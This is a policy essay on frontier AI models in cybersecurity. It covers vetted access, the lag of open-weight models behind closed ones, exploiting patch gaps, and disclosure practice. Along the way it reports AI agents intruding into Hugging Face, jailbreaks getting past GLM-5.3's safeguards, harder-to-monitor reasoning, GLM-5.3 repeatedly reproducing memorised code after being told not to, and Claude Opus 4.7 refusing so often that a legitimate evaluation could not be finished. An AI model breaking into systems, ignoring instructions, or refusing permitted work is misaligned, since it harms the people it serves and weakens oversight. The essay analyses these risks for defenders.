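### Who should have access

People who favour broad access can point out that defenders far outnumber the staff of a few selected companies. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program, or the only technician at a small hospital, may never apply for vetting, or may not pass. Any vulnerability they miss is left for someone else to find. And if attackers can get similar abilities elsewhere, for instance from an open-weight model, restrictions mostly limit the people who follow the rules.

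The trouble with this argument is timing. Suppose an attacker needs one day to turn a newly found vulnerability into an attack, and a defender needs 30 days to write a fix and get it installed. If both start on the same day, the attacker has 29 days to use the vulnerability. A 30-day head start for defenders would remove that window, at least for the vulnerabilities they find first. The argument about other sources also depends on how good those sources are. A model clearly ahead of its rivals gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere, though perhaps not for long.

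Vetted access is meant to provide that head start, but a company can check a customer's identity much more easily than the customer's intentions. It also lets a private company decide who counts as a defender, and large organisations with lawyers and security departments will tend to find the process easier. To help with the cost, OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its page *Daybreak*. The credits should help, but they also bring in future customers, and the technician at the small hospital faces obstacles besides money.

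The simplest argument for withholding the model is that nobody can take back help once an attacker has received it. OpenAI admits that jailbreaks probably exist and that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor, so on this view it should wait. Supporters of release can reply that waiting also keeps the tool from defenders, and that a model can be dangerous before its release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased research model, and no customer was involved. An unreleased model still needs isolation and monitoring, and somebody may steal it.

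That reply is a stronger argument against withholding a model forever than against withholding it for a few months. A delay would have given OpenAI time to test its safeguards against more attackers, and the chosen defenders could have used the model in the meantime. The 27 days between the August warning and the release left little time for either.

Of the three policies, vetted access seems the best fit for a model like Astra, because filters and refusals can't separate legitimate testers from attackers. But it works only if small defenders can get approval quickly enough and the safeguards hold for everyone else. OpenAI's policy is a mixture, since the public uses the same model, with refusals and filters holding back its most dangerous skills. If those safeguards fail, a member of the public has much of what a vetted defender has, a risk that withholding the model would avoid.

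### What changed with GPT-6.2

On 5 November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for vetted users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the limits that researchers set. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that it is a version of Astra. A separate model lets OpenAI improve its help for defenders without giving the same abilities to every user of the general model.

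Twelve days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper companion, GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra's rating stayed the same, but the new version was faster and cheaper to run, as the runs on Zero Energy later showed. Sol's rating rose. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Sol High, one level below Critical, when it released the model on 22 September. It rated GPT-6.2 Sol Critical, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports.

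Within eight weeks, a model that OpenAI markets for everyday work had received the same rating that delayed the company's most powerful model in the summer. The cheaper model is likely to have more users, so even if the safeguards work as well as before, they will have to identify more attackers and will interrupt more people who have done nothing wrong.

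## Defenders, downloadable models and what researchers publish

Defenders who have access to a capable model can use it to attack their own systems before somebody else does. According to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, its staff spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of the cloud platform its researchers use. The copy held no real data but had the same defences as the original, so the findings applied to both.

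One model started with an ordinary researcher's access and found a way to reach other people's data in five linked steps, using less than £150 worth of tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought routine review would probably have missed it. They have since closed the route.

The team had a model read the source code, had an agent probe the running system alone, and had a security researcher direct a model and approve each action. Reading the source code took the least preparation and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of these were exaggerated or described something nobody could exploit. Only experienced engineers who knew the code could sort the reports, so this method took the most staff time. The five-step route came from the other two methods. When an agent reaches forbidden data, it shows that its route works, which is hard to establish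 by reading code.

The whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens. AISI doesn't put a price on its engineers' time, which must have cost far more.

The exercise also tested AISI's alerting systems. A basic commercial one flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. The agents' persistence left traces, as it did at Perplexity.

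### Breaking a chain at one link

The chain was more useful to AISI than a list of separate flaws would have been. A flaw that looks minor by itself can go unfixed for months while engineers deal with more alarming ones. Once they know that five such flaws connect, they can stop the attack by fixing whichever is easiest. In 2011, Hutchins and colleagues made the same argument about human intruders.

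Fixing one link in a chain stops an attacker only if they have no other route. In the office burglary, moving the desk key out of reception stops a thief who relies on it, but not one who knows that the manager's assistant may also keep the combination. A stronger lock on the outside door stops both, because both routes begin there. Defenders gain most from fixing a link that many chains share, and they have to find several chains to identify it.

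Defenders have some advantages in this search. AISI could give the models its private source code and let them fail any number of times, whereas an outsider usually lacks the code and risks setting off alarms. But an attacker needs only one route that works, while the defender has to sort real reports from false ones and then make repairs without breaking a service people depend on.

### Repairs that arrive too late

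A known flaw remains dangerous until it is repaired, and publishing the repair can reveal the flaw to attackers. Software makers often publish a fix in their code before users receive it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested how well an AI model could use this delay, known as the patch gap. They used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, released in August 2026.

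GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on each of the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information available when each version came out. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. In one attempt, the browser's other protections stopped the first exploit. A single-pass pipeline would have ended there, but the model abandoned approaches that failed and added further stages until the attack worked.

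Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and early tests. An attacker might spend less, since some of that money went toward building a realistic offline environment. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending.

All the attacks on the most recent Firefox versions relied on a second, previously unpublished vulnerability. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, which fixed it on 27 October. The fix blocked a step in several attack chains, and Ament and colleagues expect it to make similar attacks harder.

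Both browsers now release updates every week, which is fast compared with most software. If a fix becomes public just after one release, users must wait seven days for the next. An attacker who takes two days to write an exploit can then use it for five days, even against people who install every update immediately.

As AI models find more vulnerabilities, developers also have more to fix. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Zhipu's claim that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. That is about nine per project, which a large company can handle but a volunteer working in their spare time may not. Open-source projects are likely to receive many such reports because any model can read their code. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier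 AI* reports that the NCSC expects people to search open-source code extensively with AI.

Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall. The answer probably differs between organisations, since one that takes months to install an update gains little from learning about its flaws sooner. In an assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC considered it almost certain that a divide would open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. Besides finding flaws, AI can help defenders detect threats, investigate them and automate responses, according to AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. These uses could shorten the delays that attackers exploit.

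### How far open-weight models trail

How much time defenders have also depends on how soon attackers can download a model as good as the best restricted ones. In July 2026, AISI compared two open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service or its partners.

On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the 32-step company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI considers the result on The Last Ones weaker evidence because it has far fewer cyber ranges than short tasks.

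| Model | Weights | Cost of a 100-million-token run | Progress on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | About $85 | 16 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | About $85 | Similar to GLM-5.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $46 | 11 steps on average |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 | Less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The average for GLM-5.2 comes from CAISI, which found that the most capable American models reached 28.5 steps.

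Estimates of how far the newer GLM-5.3 lags behind the leading American systems vary. CAISI's parent agency put the gap at about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry combined scores from several tests and got a longer lag.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each test measures. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 turned vulnerabilities into working attacks in 12% of attempts, close to the 14% for Claude Mythos. It did less well on whole attacks, completing 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in Irregular's tests. That was the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model, but GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 scenarios from a somewhat different set. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3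 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular first saw this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, released eight months before GLM-5.3. Open-weight models therefore seem to be closer to the frontier in writing exploits than in completing attack chains.

If the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy, would appear between January and April 2027. This is a rough guide at best, since AISI warned that its July results can't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in the spring.

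### What a cheap run buys

One run with Opus 4.6 costs as much as 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Whether the cheaper model is better value depends on how likely each run is to succeed. If it had a 1% chance of completing The Last Ones, 71 independent runs would give it a 51% chance of finishing at least once. If it can't get past one of the steps at all, extra runs won't help it finish.

AISI's ten runs per model are too few to tell these cases apart, because a model with a 1% chance of success would fail all ten about 90% of the time. But V4-Pro made so little progress that its real chance was probably much lower than 1%.

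The price difference does matter for work that both models can do. V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on the tasks that those two always solved. These comparisons leave out every task that the cheaper model sometimes failed, so they don't show the cost of completing a long chain.

The prices are also what the developers charge to run the models on their own servers, where they could in principle watch for misuse. An attacker who wants to avoid any monitoring has to run the model privately, which requires expensive hardware for large models. In practice, monitoring may be a weak deterrent, since Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 through several providers, including Z.ai, without triggering any safeguards.

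### Limits that last a few months

AISI calls the months between a restricted model and an open-weight equivalent "preparation time" for defenders. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders at first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after the announcement, the same researchers wrote that similarly capable models "have now arrived". The head start was useful to the extent that software makers had fixed those vulnerabilities and users had installed the fixes by then, but the number of vulnerabilities found doesn't measure this.

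Zhipu used a shorter version of the same approach. It delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety work and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Hospitals can seldom update their equipment in two weeks, though that may be enough time to update a browser.

It also added filters, monitoring and training to refuse malicious requests. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product, but Irregular also reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of its attack tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of widely effective jailbreaks for closed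 models from xAI and Google. Those companies can still repair their safeguards, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

According to Baptista and Chen, Zhipu argues that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not just a few closed-model companies. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more. Strict safeguards can also obstruct legitimate researchers. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, couldn't finish its cyber test, and a provider's filter blocked one of the judges in the Canadian study.

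SaferAI's Henry Papadatos considers Delangue's claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The two men have different defenders in mind. Hugging Face had engineers who could act on a model's findings, while a hospital with one technician may get a long list of flaws and no extra time to fix them. Open release helps organisations that can already respond quickly the most, and it puts the others at greater risk. That favours delaying release long enough for slower organisations to make repairs, even if the model eventually becomes public.

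Governments have few ways to require one. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) identified gaps in the EU's AI Act and its code of practice that arise because developers lose control of a model after releasing it. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks so far covers certain closed frontier models but not open ones, according to The Next Web.

### What researchers release and what they hold back

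Researchers also have to decide how much of their findings to publish. Irregular gave only general descriptions of the zero-days that GPT-6 Astra found, because some may still be in systems that people use. Lohrasbi and colleagues released their study's data and source code.

The case for release is especially strong for that study, because AI judges produced its main findings and no human checked their verdicts. With the data and code, other researchers can repeat the analysis or test whether a different definition of adaptation changes the result. Defenders can also use a detailed account to find where an attack might have been stopped. The public has an interest in checking claims used to decide who may use a powerful model, but outsiders can't yet check much of OpenAI's evidence for rating Astra "Critical".

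However, attackers read the same publications. A detailed record of a successful attack could save them time, even if every technique in it is old, because much of the work is finding out which steps fit together. Defenders have to use the same information to repair every affected system, because an attacker needs only one that is still unrepaired.

Supporters of openness can reply that capable attackers will work out the details anyway, so secrecy mainly holds back defenders and honest researchers. This argument is more convincing for old techniques on a simulated network than for a zero-day in a popular database. The Canadian study used a simulated network and models that newer ones outperform, so releasing its data seems reasonable. Publishing Irregular's details could have exposed people who had no fix to install.

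Researchers can provide much of the public benefit without publishing details of the attack. AISI's account of its cloud test gives the cost, the number of steps, the failures of its alarms and the problem of false reports, which is enough for another organisation to decide whether to try the same exercise. But outcomes alone are less useful for checking whether a result is right. Independent reviewers with confidential access can do some of that checking, as METR and Redwood Research did after the Hugging Face intrusion, but everyone else has to trust the reviewers.

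Another drawback of publishing test material is that models may memorise it. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Pogorelec reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can notice what has changed without understanding why the change is dangerous. In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did. Evaluators therefore have a reason to keep some tests private even when they would be useless to an attacker.

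### Telling the maker first

Security researchers already balance secrecy and openness for individual vulnerabilities through coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to prepare a fix and then publishes the details. Researchers often set a deadline, commonly around 90 days, so that a maker can't keep the flaw secret indefinitely by doing nothing.

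Epoch told Mozilla about the unpublished Firefox vulnerability. Mozilla released a fix on 27 October, and the researchers published their findings three days later. Irregular says it is disclosing all the vulnerabilities Astra found to the organisations responsible.

If an AI model can turn a published fix into an exploit within two days, the private period has to last until the fix reaches users, not just until it is written. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to deploy. That is awkward for open-source projects, whose developers normally discuss and review changes in public.

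The deadline works only if reports arrive at a rate the maker can manage. If a small project receives 100 genuine reports at once and can repair two flaws a week, it will have fixed about 26 after 90 days, and the other 74 will become public unfixed. Extending the deadline leaves users exposed for longer to anyone who finds the same flaws independently, and such discoveries are more likely when many people can run similar models. Finders would help the maker keep up more by confirming each flaw and supplying a tested repair with each report than by allowing more time.

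Coordinated disclosure works less well for research on how agents attack than for vulnerabilities. The maker of a vulnerable product can usually fix the flaw, after which the details are less dangerous. A better way for an agent to recover from failed attempts would work against many products, so no single maker could fix the problem, and there would be no obvious date after which the method was safe to publish.
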